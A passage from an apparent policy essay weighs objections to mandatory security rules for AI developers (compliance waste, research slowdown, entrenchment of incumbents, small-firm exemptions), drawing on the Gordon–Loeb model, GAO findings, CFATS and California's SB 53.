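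Some of that paperwork is useful, because a company can't restrict access without recording who has it. But suppose all of it were waste, and a rule made the developer in the earlier Gordon–Loeb example raise its security budget from $347 million to the socially optimal $1,314 million. If 44% of the new budget bought no protection, the chance of theft would fall from 4.5% to 2.4% instead of 1.4%. The rule would still save the developer and everyone else together an expected $1.1 billion, about half of what it would save with no waste. It would do more harm than good only if nearly two thirds of the budget were wasted. The checklist objection therefore supports using live tests rather than document reviews, but it is a weak reason to have no rule, at least if outsiders stand to lose as much as the example assumes.

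A mandate could also slow research, and this seems to me the objection on which the experience of the three industries helps least. Security measures can interrupt work at power companies too. GAO reports that some control devices have to go offline before anyone can install a security fix, and that a bad fix can disrupt the equipment, so operators test each one first. But power plants aren't racing to invent new technology, as AI laboratories are. We can't tell from any of the three industries how much a month's delay would harm an AI laboratory, or how many researchers would leave if they had to work under CIP-style access rules.

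The evidence on whether CFATS entrenched established firms is mixed. Paul's argument that it kept newcomers out is plausible, because a small company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a fence and a compliance officer. 3E reports that industry groups want the programme back, as one would expect if the rules protected established firms. But the companies GAO interviewed said they missed it because they had lost the watchlist checks.

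Lawmakers usually deal with this objection by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything could train a very capable model without being subject to those duties, and it would be as attractive a target for a foreign intelligence service as the Littleton utility. Anthropic's proposal would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue. Research spending is a better indicator than revenue of whether a developer has a model worth stealing, but the model's capability would be a better test than either.
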